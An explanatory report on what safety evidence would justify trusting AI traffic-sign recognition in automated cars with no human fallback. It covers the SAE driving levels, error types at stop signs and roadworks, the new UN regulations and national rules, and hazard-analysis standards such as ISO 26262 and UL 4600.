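# Safety evidence for AI road-sign recognition in vehicles that drive without a human fallback

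## Driving levels, sign recognition and the missing human

Traffic sign recognition means finding road signs in camera images and working out what they require of a vehicle. Many ordinary cars already do this and show the current speed limit on the dashboard, where the driver can use or ignore it. A self-driving car acts on the result, braking for a stop sign or slowing for roadworks, and if it gets a sign wrong, there may be nobody watching the road to notice. The engineers who build these cars and the authorities who approve them therefore need to know what evidence would justify trusting a camera and a trained model to read the signs.

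### Who watches the road

Most discussions of how much a person still has to do use the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an engineering standards body, wrote the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 sorts systems by who steers, accelerates and brakes, who watches the road and responds to it, and who performs the fallback, meaning whatever has to happen when the system can no longer drive as intended. At levels 0 and 1, the driver does most or all of this. Levels 2 to 5 divide the work as follows.

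| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task are called an automated driving system (ADS). The sign recogniser is the part of the ADS that finds road signs in camera images and works out their meaning.

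A level 2 feature may steer and brake for an hour, but SAE International describes its detection and response as limited. There are events it cannot recognise, and the driver has to watch for them, so if a level 2 car runs a stop sign, the driver has failed to stop. At level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) takes over the watching. The person in the driver's seat need not look at the road but must still respond to a takeover request, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. SAE compares the request to a ringing telephone, which people notice without having monitored the telephone.

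The human fallback at level 3 works for problems that the ADS detects or that a person can feel, such as a burst tyre. It does little when the recogniser misses a sign and the ADS doesn't detect the error, because the car issues no takeover request, the person feels nothing unusual, and they may be reading. A level 3 car therefore has a human fallback but no human check on its reading of signs. At levels 4 and 5 there is no human fallback either. Everyone on board is a passenger and free to sleep, so the ADS has to bring the vehicle to safety by itself, although some operators employ remote assistants who advise a vehicle when it requests help.

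The fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition is loose enough to cover both a car parked on the shoulder and one stopped in its lane. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous; its author had proposed a hierarchy of such conditions years earlier to make the term more precise.

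The limited conditions in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and other circumstances for which the makers designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a feature for low-speed motorway traffic in fair weather, on well-marked roads that are not under construction. A system with this ODD still needs to recognise roadworks signs, because SAE describes level 3 and 4 features as enforcing their own ODD limits, and a sign is often the first evidence that a stretch of road is under construction. An ADS that fails to read the sign may continue outside its ODD without any indication that it has left.

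A feature's level is not evidence that it has any of these abilities, because manufacturers assign the level by what they intend the feature to do. SAE states that no set of tests can establish a feature's level and that J3016 sets no performance requirements.

### From the image to the brakes

A conventional sign recogniser works in steps, beginning with a camera that takes many pictures a second. Other sensors cannot easily replace the camera because signs are small, depend on colour and carry their meaning in symbols, whereas lidar (ranging by laser) and radar mostly provide geometry, according to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026).

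*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a sign detection system developed at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that a sign 200 metres away may fill as little as 10 by 10 pixels. Slowing from speed v₁ to speed v₂ at a constant braking rate a takes a distance of (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a. With gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 208 metres to slow from 120 to 60 km/h. To reach a lower motorway limit at the right speed without braking harder, the car would have to start slowing while the number on the sign is still too blurred to read.

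The next step is detection, in which a neural network marks the regions of the image that probably contain a sign. Lazar and colleagues add lidar at this step because the reflective coating on signs returns a strong laser echo even in darkness. The echo helps to locate the sign, but the system still has to rely mainly on the camera to identify what the sign means. Classification then assigns the marked region to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "limit 60". Usually the model gives every class a score and selects the class with the highest one.

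Tracking links the results from successive frames, so that a hundred pictures of one sign count as one sign. An encounter is the car's whole approach to one physical sign, however many frames it spans. Tracking is difficult because the sign's image grows faster as the car gets closer. At 120 km/h, the car travels from 200 to 100 metres away in three seconds, and a sign that began 10 pixels wide gains another 10. Travelling from 50 to 25 metres away takes three-quarters of a second and adds 40 pixels. Common tracking methods assume steady motion across the image, which suits pedestrians better than signs, so Lazar and colleagues replaced that assumption with two models that allow for acceleration. Good tracking also lets the recogniser combine evidence from several frames, so one bad frame need not determine the result.

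After the recogniser has detected and classified a sign, the ADS still has to determine whether the sign applies to this vehicle. A speed limit may apply only to the exit lane, or only during the hours shown on a plate below the sign, and a temporary limit still applies after the sign is out of view. The Qualcomm system has a separate stage that estimates how much of the sign is hidden, whether it is readable and whether it is relevant to the road.

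The ADS can then compare the result with a stored map, which serves as a second channel, or another source of the same information. Finally, it passes the result to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Choices at this late stage can matter as much as the quality of the image model. In the research system of *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), the recogniser discards very small detections, ranks the others in a fixed order with stop signs first, and passes short text notices to a language model that drives. Discarding small detections keeps the vehicle from acting on signs that are still too far away to matter, but it also leaves less distance for braking.

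An end-to-end driving model replaces all these steps with one neural network that turns camera images directly into a path or steering and speed commands. It need not produce intermediate results such as "stop sign, own lane, 40 metres", so engineers often cannot tell from its output why the car failed to stop. This makes it harder to argue that such models are safe.

### A stop sign and a temporary limit

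An ADS can miss a sign, misclassify it, detect one that isn't there, or assign it to the wrong lane. All four errors can occur with a permanent stop sign where a side road meets a main road, and with a temporary 60 km/h sign at roadworks on a motorway where the limit is normally 120 km/h.

A miss is an encounter in which the recogniser does not report a relevant sign in time for the car to act on it. A recogniser that correctly classifies a stop sign from 8 metres away, at 50 km/h, has still missed it, because even very hard braking cannot stop the car in that distance. The car then enters the junction at speed, across traffic that has priority. The main road is perhaps empty most of the time, so a recogniser can miss many stop signs before one miss leads to a crash.

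If the recogniser mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, the car slows down, detects no traffic and carries on. That is harmless at an open junction, but authorities tend to put stop signs where the view is poor. A false detection, such as taking a stop sign in an advertisement for a real one, makes the car brake where the driver behind has no reason to expect it. The ADS can also assign a sign to the wrong lane. The car may then stop for a neighbouring road's sign, as after a false detection, or drive through its own stop sign because the ADS has assigned it to the neighbouring road, as after a miss.

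If the ADS misses the roadworks speed-limit sign, the car drives past workers and through narrowed lanes at twice the permitted speed. Misclassifying the sign can have the same result. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives the confusion of 60 with 120 km/h as an example of a dangerous error, and reports experiments in which a model frequently classified a 20 limit as 70. A false detection, for example of a 60 sign printed on the back of a lorry, slows the car to half the speed of surrounding traffic. Assigning an exit-lane limit to the main carriageway has much the same effect. If the ADS assigns the roadworks limit to the exit lane alone, the car continues at 120 km/h.

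The main difference between the two signs is whether the map can expose a recognition error. The stop sign has been there for years, so a good map contains it and can reveal a miss. The temporary limit may have gone up last night. If the map still holds the permanent limit of 120 km/h, it will match the recogniser's mistake, and an ADS that treats agreement between the two channels as confirmation will assign the wrong limit more confidence than it would without a map.

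An accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, because it counts every wrong class equally. Gao and colleagues note that confusing a school-crossing sign with a cycle-crossing sign is fairly harmless, since both mean the driver should take care. They rank such errors using failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways something can fail and scores each one. They score risk as R = P × S, the probability of the error times its severity. They leave out the method's usual third factor, the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm, because their recogniser works in real time. At level 2, an attentive driver provides much of that chance of detection.

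### Broken, limited or badly specified

A vehicle may miss a sign because of a hardware fault, such as a loose connector that freezes the camera image. It may also miss one because of a functional insufficiency, a design limit that causes harm although nothing is broken, such as a model's inability to read a faded sign. Often the limit appears only under a triggering condition like low sun. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, distinguishes the two causes. In its original text, which the Commission has since amended, "functional safety" concerns malfunctions and "operational safety" concerns hazards without any system fault, with "false/missed detection" as the example of an insufficiency.

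With a gap in the specification, by contrast, the system meets all its requirements, but the requirements leave something out. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* includes only three speed limits among its classes, 30, 60 and 90 km/h. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a recogniser limited to those classes could not correctly identify a temporary limit of 40 km/h, and more training on the same classes would not help. A requirement to halt at every stop sign would also leave a gap. SAE International mentions, in another context, police using a loudspeaker to tell traffic to disregard a stop sign, and a car that met the requirement would disobey them.

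In J3016, the fallback begins after a system failure, which SAE defines as a malfunction, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A recogniser can misread a clean sign at noon, inside the ODD and with every component working, without meeting either condition. The fallback of a level 4 car therefore does not protect against that error unless something else in the ADS detects it.

Whether anything can notice an error depends partly on the kind of uncertainty involved. Some uncertainty comes from the image. Rain on the lens, motion blur or a sign only 10 pixels wide can remove the difference between a 60 and an 80. More training data can't restore that difference, but a closer view or a better camera may. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better data could reduce it. A typical example is a sharp image of a foreign roadworks sign whose design was absent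 from the training data. Lazar and colleagues report that models trained on one region's signs often fail in regions with other standards.

If blur or distance makes a sign hard to read, the car can slow down and wait for better frames. If the model has not learned the sign, the next fifty frames may all produce the same wrong answer, which tracking could then treat as strong agreement. The class scores do not reliably show which problem the car has because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a high score does not always mean a correct answer.

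### Why level 2 figures do not carry over

Developers who want to show that an ADS is safe enough usually write a safety case. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They also want the safety requirements for the machine-learning component to account for any human oversight or fallback, including known human weaknesses such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

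Level 2 cars have covered enormous distances, but their road record is weak evidence in a safety case for a driverless car because it measures the recogniser and the driver together. Let m be the share of sign encounters that the recogniser misses, and d the share of those misses that the driver fails to correct. The share of signs that the car disobeys because of a miss is m × d with a driver and m without one.

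Lazar and colleagues report that their camera-and-lidar system failed to detect 0.49% of signs, or about one in 200, across 221,068 test sequences from the company's own recordings. This figure excludes signs that were detected but misclassified or assigned to the wrong lane. Suppose that a level 2 car misses signs at that rate, passes 100 relevant signs a day, and has a driver who corrects 49 out of 50 misses (the last two figures are invented). The car then disobeys a sign about once in 100 days. Without the driver, a car with the same camera and software would disobey a sign about every other day.

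No one can simply divide out the driver's effect, because d is rarely known and is unlikely to be constant. Low sun that blinds the camera may also dazzle the driver, so the driver could be least able to help when the recogniser is most likely to fail. Automation bias may raise d as the recogniser improves and the driver relaxes. The figures also reflect selection, because at level 2 the driver decides when to switch the system on, and a careful driver may well switch it off before roadworks.

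SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses at levels 1 and 2 that are caused by inherent design limits and do not otherwise prevent the system from doing its part of the driving. Failure counts based on this definition may therefore omit cases where a level 2 recogniser misses a faded stop sign. At level 4, the same lapse is an error by the vehicle, because the ADS alone is responsible for reading the sign.

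Road tests of level 4 prototypes can also mix the system's performance with a human's. SAE classes such a car as level 4 even while a test driver sits in it, ready to intervene, so the label on a test record is not enough to tell whether a human was correcting the car's mistakes. A count of errors at the recogniser's output, from these tests or from level 2 cars, could carry over to a driverless car if every encounter with a sign is logged before any driver reacts, the hardware and software are the same, and the roads and weather match the driverless car's ODD.

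## What regulators require before and after approval

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover automated driving systems. Under both, a manufacturer must show that its car obeys traffic rules, which the car cannot do without knowing what the signs along its route require. Neither regulation specifies how often the car must read a sign correctly. The manufacturer proposes its own standard of proof and has to persuade an assessor to accept it.

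### Legal force and starting date

The two texts share a technical basis and both cover level 3 and above, but they differ in legal force. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law. A country that finds it cannot do so has to give the forum its reasons in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety agency.

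A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. No manufacturer can obtain an approval under the regulation before it enters into force, so there is no record yet of which evidence on sign reading an authority has accepted or refused.

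Much of the detail is in a separate guidance document, still in draft, which explains the requirements without adding obligations. It may be adopted in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks and summarises the UN's papers on vehicle rules.

### What the manufacturer submits

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes a system that covers development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, with regular internal and external audits. For a sign recogniser, the system might include a procedure for finding out when a road authority introduces a new roadworks sign and adding that sign to the training data.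 Auditors can confirm that the procedure exists and that staff follow it, but they would need separate test results to know whether the recogniser can read the new sign.

Those results belong in the safety case, which has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer describes the ODD, identifies hazards and argues that it has dealt with them. For the stop sign, the manufacturer might claim that the car stops before the line at every stop sign in its ODD, and support that claim with an analysis of what could go wrong and with test results. Many developers build this argument using the ISO and UL standards covered in the next section.

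How much testing is enough depends on what the tests cover. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists four things to consider together: the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of them can robustly document coverage alone. For example, a manufacturer might test every sign in the national catalogue in dry daylight, and test heavy rain on roads without temporary signs. Both sets of tests would look complete, but neither would include a roadworks speed limit in the rain.

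The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, stresses that no single method is sufficient. Amendments prepared for the June vote also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A simulator that draws every sign clean and upright could support claims about braking for a stop sign, but hardly any about faded signs. A later section describes experiments on whether simulated images predict real performance.

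An authority or its assessor can also run confirmatory tests. Under the draft guidance, the assessor may choose scenarios with the manufacturer's claims in mind and may place them inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A good scenario for a sign recogniser would be a temporary 60 km/h sign on a stretch where the car's map still shows 120. Such tests catch gross defects and false claims but are much worse at finding rare errors. A recogniser that misses one sign in 200, roughly the detection failure rate that Lazar and colleagues reported for their own system, would detect every sign in a 20-sign test about nine times in ten.

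### Monitoring after approval

The manufacturer still has duties after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The manufacturer also has to investigate what happened and use the findings to update its hazard analysis.

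A missed sign often leaves no event to report. If a car fails to recognize a stop sign at an empty junction, it drives through without a collision, and its log contains no stop sign. Someone would have to compare the log with a map or go through the images to find the error. Even then, the manufacturer may not have to treat it as an unreasonable risk. Under guidance that SAE International proposed in spring 2026, a performance issue counts as an unreasonable risk only if analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is. This test is sensible for an isolated lane-change fault, but for signs it requires a count of misses, which the manufacturer doesn't have unless it has set out to collect one.

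The cars must carry a data recorder, and the June amendments to the Global Technical Regulation require images from 7 seconds before a recorded event to 7 seconds after it. A car at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in 7 seconds, so if it misses a stop sign and crashes in the junction, the sign should be in the footage. At 120 km/h, it covers 233 metres in that time. If it misses a roadworks sign and hits a worker's vehicle a kilometre later, there will be images of the crash but not of the sign, unless the manufacturer keeps more than the minimum. Investigators could establish that the car was speeding, but not whether the sign was hidden, faded or legible.

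### Traffic rules and the car's response to failure

Under the UN rules, the automated driving system (ADS) must comply with traffic rules throughout its operational design domain (ODD) and detect and respond to the objects and events that matter for driving. These requirements apply to the behaviour of the whole car and don't mandate any particular technology. A manufacturer may therefore rely on a map for permanent stop signs and use the camera only as a check. It has less choice with temporary speed limits, because the map may not contain them. If its safety case relies on maps, the manufacturer has to explain how the system will get information about signs put up the night before.

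In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on instructions from police and other "road safety agents", which may reach a car through lights, sirens, spoken messages, written signs or the message board on a patrol car. Under the proposal, the automated driving system (ADS) needs a strategy for detecting and responding to these instructions. At level 3 it may hand control to the person in the driver's seat, and other cars may use remote help or let the officer drive. The guidance covers part of what a requirement to stop at every stop sign leaves unspecified. It also makes the recognition task harder, because a handwritten "road closed" board does not belong to any fixed list of sign classes.

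The rules treat failures separately from ordinary driving and from critical situations such as an imminent collision. For failures, the June amendments call for the manufacturer to describe how the feature responds, including by fallback, redundancy, diversity of systems or the removal of some automated functions. Two identical cameras would be redundancy, while a camera and a map would be diversity. No fallback starts when the recogniser misreads a sign but nothing is broken, so the manufacturer has to address that error in its evidence on ordinary driving.

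When the fallback starts, it ends in what the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition", their term for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal by SAE International that a car leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules on the way, whether or not its fallback can call on a person. "Safe location" is broad, and in September 2026 Canada proposed adding examples of where the car may stop, such as the shoulder, a parking spot and its own lane, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The same month, the UK listed open questions, including how to define the condition and what the car must do once it has reached it. The June vote did not settle these questions, which matter in practice at roadworks with narrowed lanes and no shoulder.

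The UK also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority could probably work around most of these mismatches, but two authorities might do so differently and would then have to recognise each other's approvals.

### The level 3 precedent

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first UN regulation to permit level 3 driving. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car using such a system will rarely encounter stop signs but will encounter many speed limits, including temporary ones.

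Under the regulation, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop the car, except after a severe failure. At 120 km/h the car travels 333 metres in that time and reaches a sign 200 metres ahead in 6 seconds. If the first roadworks sign also marks the edge of the ODD, the car will pass it before the 10 seconds are over, even if the recogniser reads the sign at the first opportunity.

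A level 3 system needs to know about roadworks in advance, from a map, a traffic service or advance warning signs, or it must be able to drive safely inside them for some time. If the car misses the sign, it doesn't ask the driver to take over, so the 10-second takeover period doesn't begin.

Several governments think the newer rules are unclear about handovers at short notice. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, proposed requiring a level 3 feature to enter a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time for a handover. They argue that an unprepared person cannot safely take back control. They would also require the person taking over to be physically in a position to operate the controls. Regulation No. 157 is also moving towards the newer model. The UN's working party on automated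 vehicles agreed in September to amend its safety management provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The competent and careful driver

Both texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The phrase does not refer to an actual person or specify a crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a July 2026 proposal for explaining it. Manufacturers would treat the driver as a general concept for comparison, explain how they determine and apply it, and allow for national differences. They could base their approach on a reference driver, on behaviour, or on a combination of the two. The guidance would not presume any approach to be better.

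In the reference-driver approach, a manufacturer compares the automated driving system (ADS) with a model of a human driver or with data about real drivers. Regulation No. 157 contains an early example, a model of how quickly an attentive driver brakes when another car cuts in. To make the same comparison for signs, a manufacturer would need to know what share of stop signs careful drivers overlook. That share can't be calculated from crash records, because most drivers who overlook a stop sign cross the junction without crashing. Roadside observers would see which cars failed to stop, but they could not easily distinguish drivers who never saw the sign from those who saw it and rolled through.

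Data on ordinary drivers would set an especially low bar at roadworks, where many drivers exceed temporary limits that they have read correctly. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should select, process and interpret such data appropriately. Removing habitual speeders from the data is a reasonable way to represent careful drivers, but the manufacturer decides which drivers to exclude, and that decision largely determines how good the ADS has to be.

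A behaviour-based approach would start from what a competent driver does. The driver stops before the line, looks both ways and gives way, and slows to 60 km/h before reaching the roadworks sign. Assessors can check all of this on a track, but the list does not include a tolerable failure rate. Even careful drivers occasionally miss signs, so requiring perfection would demand more than a competent driver achieves. To justify anything less than perfection, the manufacturer would probably still need data on human drivers.

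Software's misses may also be distributed differently from human drivers' misses, which an average miss rate does not show. Only some drivers will miss a faded stop sign, but a fleet of cars running the same model may miss it every time in the same light until someone repaints it. Such a fleet could miss fewer signs overall than careful drivers and still be far more dangerous at that junction. A manufacturer that uses the human benchmark would do well to report how its system's misses are distributed as well as how many there are.

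### Europe and Britain

The EU approves vehicles before they go on sale, and it had rules for driverless ones before the UN did. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. The European Commission has since amended it, and a consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon after the June vote.

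The original text of the EU regulation gives one number, an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, and allows manufacturers to use other measures if they can justify them. The limit applies to the whole vehicle, and deriving a requirement for the sign recogniser from it takes a good deal of guesswork. Suppose that a car passes 10 stop signs an hour and that one missed stop sign in 10,000 leads to a death (both figures are invented). The car could then miss one stop sign in 10,000 and stay within the limit, provided it caused no deaths in any other way. If one miss in 1,000 led to a death, the tolerable miss rate would fall to one in 100,000. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten what share of misses end in a death, so the same legal limit could support very different requirements for the recogniser.

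In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, which is essentially the UN benchmark. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to travel legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This definition accepts that an approved car will sometimes break a traffic rule, including one shown on a sign, but it doesn't put a number on "acceptably low". Gardner expects the UN standards to inform the technical requirements at approval, while the Act adds authorisation, operator licensing and regulation of vehicles in use. In July 2026 the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation.

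### China and the United States

China seems to want more detail than the UN texts contain. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that the national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds further, more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In September 2025 China had presented a method for testing whether automated cars obey the same traffic rules as human drivers. GlobalAutoRegs describes 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. Of the approaches described here, this is the closest to a driving test for signs. A long list of criteria makes it harder to leave something out, but its length doesn't show how often a car has to meet each one, or in what weather.

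In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights and other equipment. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A manufacturer whose car meets the ordinary standards therefore needs no federal approval of its sign recogniser before putting the car on the road. NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, by investigating possible defects. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and level 2 systems, but it does not cover a missed stop sign that doesn't lead to a crash. The section on cars in service covers the recalls and investigations that have followed.

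States fill some of the gap by regulating drivers and the use of vehicles, and some issue permits for driverless cars. California, for example, has separate permits for testing and deployment. The scrutiny a company faces may thus vary widely from state to state.

Recent federal activity has not changed this basic arrangement. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, but in June Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still described such bills as proposals. On 31 July, NHTSA requested comments on interim guidance for exempting automated vehicles from existing standards so that companies can deploy them commercially (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). In October it told the UN group that it was also revising its voluntary guidance on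 automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and differing local traffic laws. The comment period for that revision runs until the end of July 2027. For now, a US manufacturer can decide whether to write a safety case that mentions temporary speed limits.

### A pass mark for an assisted driver

Regulators already test sign reading in cars with human drivers. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the current speed limit from a camera, a map or both, and warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds that limit. The driver can override the system. Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 sets out the approval tests for these systems, including tests of whether they find the right limit. Regulators can therefore write a performance requirement for reading speed limits.

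A system that passes is good enough to assist a driver, who can see the road and ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard. Legislators can set the pass mark expecting the driver to correct many of the errors, but a driverless car has nobody to correct them. The tests also cover only speed limits, so a system can pass without being able to recognise a stop sign.

A useful test requirement for driverless cars would need separate results for temporary speed limits, because an overall score can hide failures at roadworks. In an invented example, a 200 km test route includes 2 km of roadworks, and the system ignores every temporary sign and repeats the limits on its map. If the score is the share of the distance over which the system has the right limit, it scores 99%. If the score is instead the share of signs read correctly, and five of the route's 50 signs are temporary, it scores at most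 90%. Neither score shows that the system failed at every sign where a mistake could endanger workers.

### The dispute over outcome-based rules

The UN drafting group deliberately left out pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Consumer advocates, carmakers and motor vehicle administrators all replied to NHTSA's request for comments on the draft.

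Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a starting point and wants regulators to evaluate the ADS as a driver. It considers the comparison insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers could use to certify their cars and NHTSA could use to check them. It argues that a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation in a country where manufacturers certify their own cars, so the agency or independent experts should assess the claims. It also asks that reports include the distance driven with the ADS active, because crash counts mean little without it.

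The organisation cites its own survey of December 2024, in which 59% of 2,130 US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. The question described a test of whether the car detects and responds to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would, but did not specifically mention signs. The survey is good evidence that the public likes the idea, but it provides no evidence about what the test should contain.

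The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wrote to NHTSA on the same day as Consumer Reports and commended the agency's efforts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the representative of OICA, the international carmakers' association, told the World Forum in March that the industry was satisfied with the drafts and that they bridge the two UN agreements and different certification systems. Flexible rules let manufacturers choose their methods, but a vague standard is also risky for them, because an authority can decide after a crash that the evidence was never adequate.

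The AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Performance-based requirements can still include numbers. One could require the car to stop at 9,999 out of 10,000 stop signs and let the manufacturer choose how, whereas a prescriptive rule would require a particular camera. The UN texts also leave the method open, but they set no such figure. Sidley notes that US law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective, and expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

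There are reasonable arguments against using a single number to score sign reading. It would treat a missed stop sign like a missed parking sign unless the rule weighted them differently. It would also depend heavily on which signs were in the test, and a manufacturer that knew them could train its model for them. Cars that use end-to-end models may have no separate sign-reading output to score. A tester can still measure whether such a car stopped at a sign, but perhaps not whether it read the sign. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that these models' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that accidents involving them are difficult to analyze. It proposed working out whether the models need their own requirements.

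These arguments count against a single overall accuracy figure, but much less against separate requirements for a few dangerous errors. These errors would be measured by what the car does, such as failing to stop at a stop sign or entering roadworks above the temporary limit. The authority could draw the test signs at random from the ODD and keep them secret. It would still have to choose an acceptable rate for each error and work out how many signs are needed to verify it.

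### A management system for AI

By contrast, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the UN's separate working group on artificial intelligence in October 2026. It would sit alongside the management systems that manufacturers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes for handling data, developing and validating models, controlling changes and monitoring the results in use. The proposal follows existing ISO standards, and the Netherlands presents it as an advantage that authorities would need neither AI test procedures for each product nor a new approval for each model update.

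Control over data and changes would be useful for a sign recogniser. It would require someone to record which countries' roadworks signs are in the training set, and developers to check that a retrained model had not become worse at older signs. Updates are the weak point because retraining changes the whole model. A version that reads temporary limits better may read faded stop signs worse, and the car's approval would be based on evidence about the previous version. Without a new approval, only the manufacturer's own staff would be sure to look for that loss, unless an auditor asked for the new version's test results.

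## Hazard analysis and the written safety argument

"The car must be safe" is too vague a requirement to test a camera against, so engineers first work out what the car could do to hurt someone, what could cause it, and how often they can tolerate each cause. They turn the results into requirements for individual parts, including the sign recogniser. The safety case is the written argument that the parts meet these requirements.

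One common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers model the controllers, sensors, actuators, people and surroundings, then look for unsafe control actions. At a stop sign, the car might fail to brake, brake too late, or move off before the road is clear. It might also brake where no stop sign applies. Engineers trace each unsafe action to possible causes. For example, the car could fail to brake because the recognition system missed the sign or because the planner did not act on a correct detection.

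### What each standard adds

Five documents guide most of this work for automated cars.

| Document | Subject | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A loose connector freezes the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions | Low sun makes a faded sign unreadable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The training data contain too few faded signs |
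| ISO/TS 5083 | A whole ADS at levels 3 and 4, including its years in service | Fleet logs reveal a junction where the cars don't stop |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | The argument omits signs that a roadworks crew has moved |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event by its severity (S0 to S3), by exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and by controllability, meaning how easily the driver can prevent harm (C0 to C3). Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest development rules at D. Events with low ratings are labeled only "quality management" (QM). Suppose a frozen camera image makes the car run a stop sign, which engineers rate S3 and E4. If an attentive driver could easily brake (C1), the result is ASIL B. Without a driver (C3), the same fault results in ASIL D.

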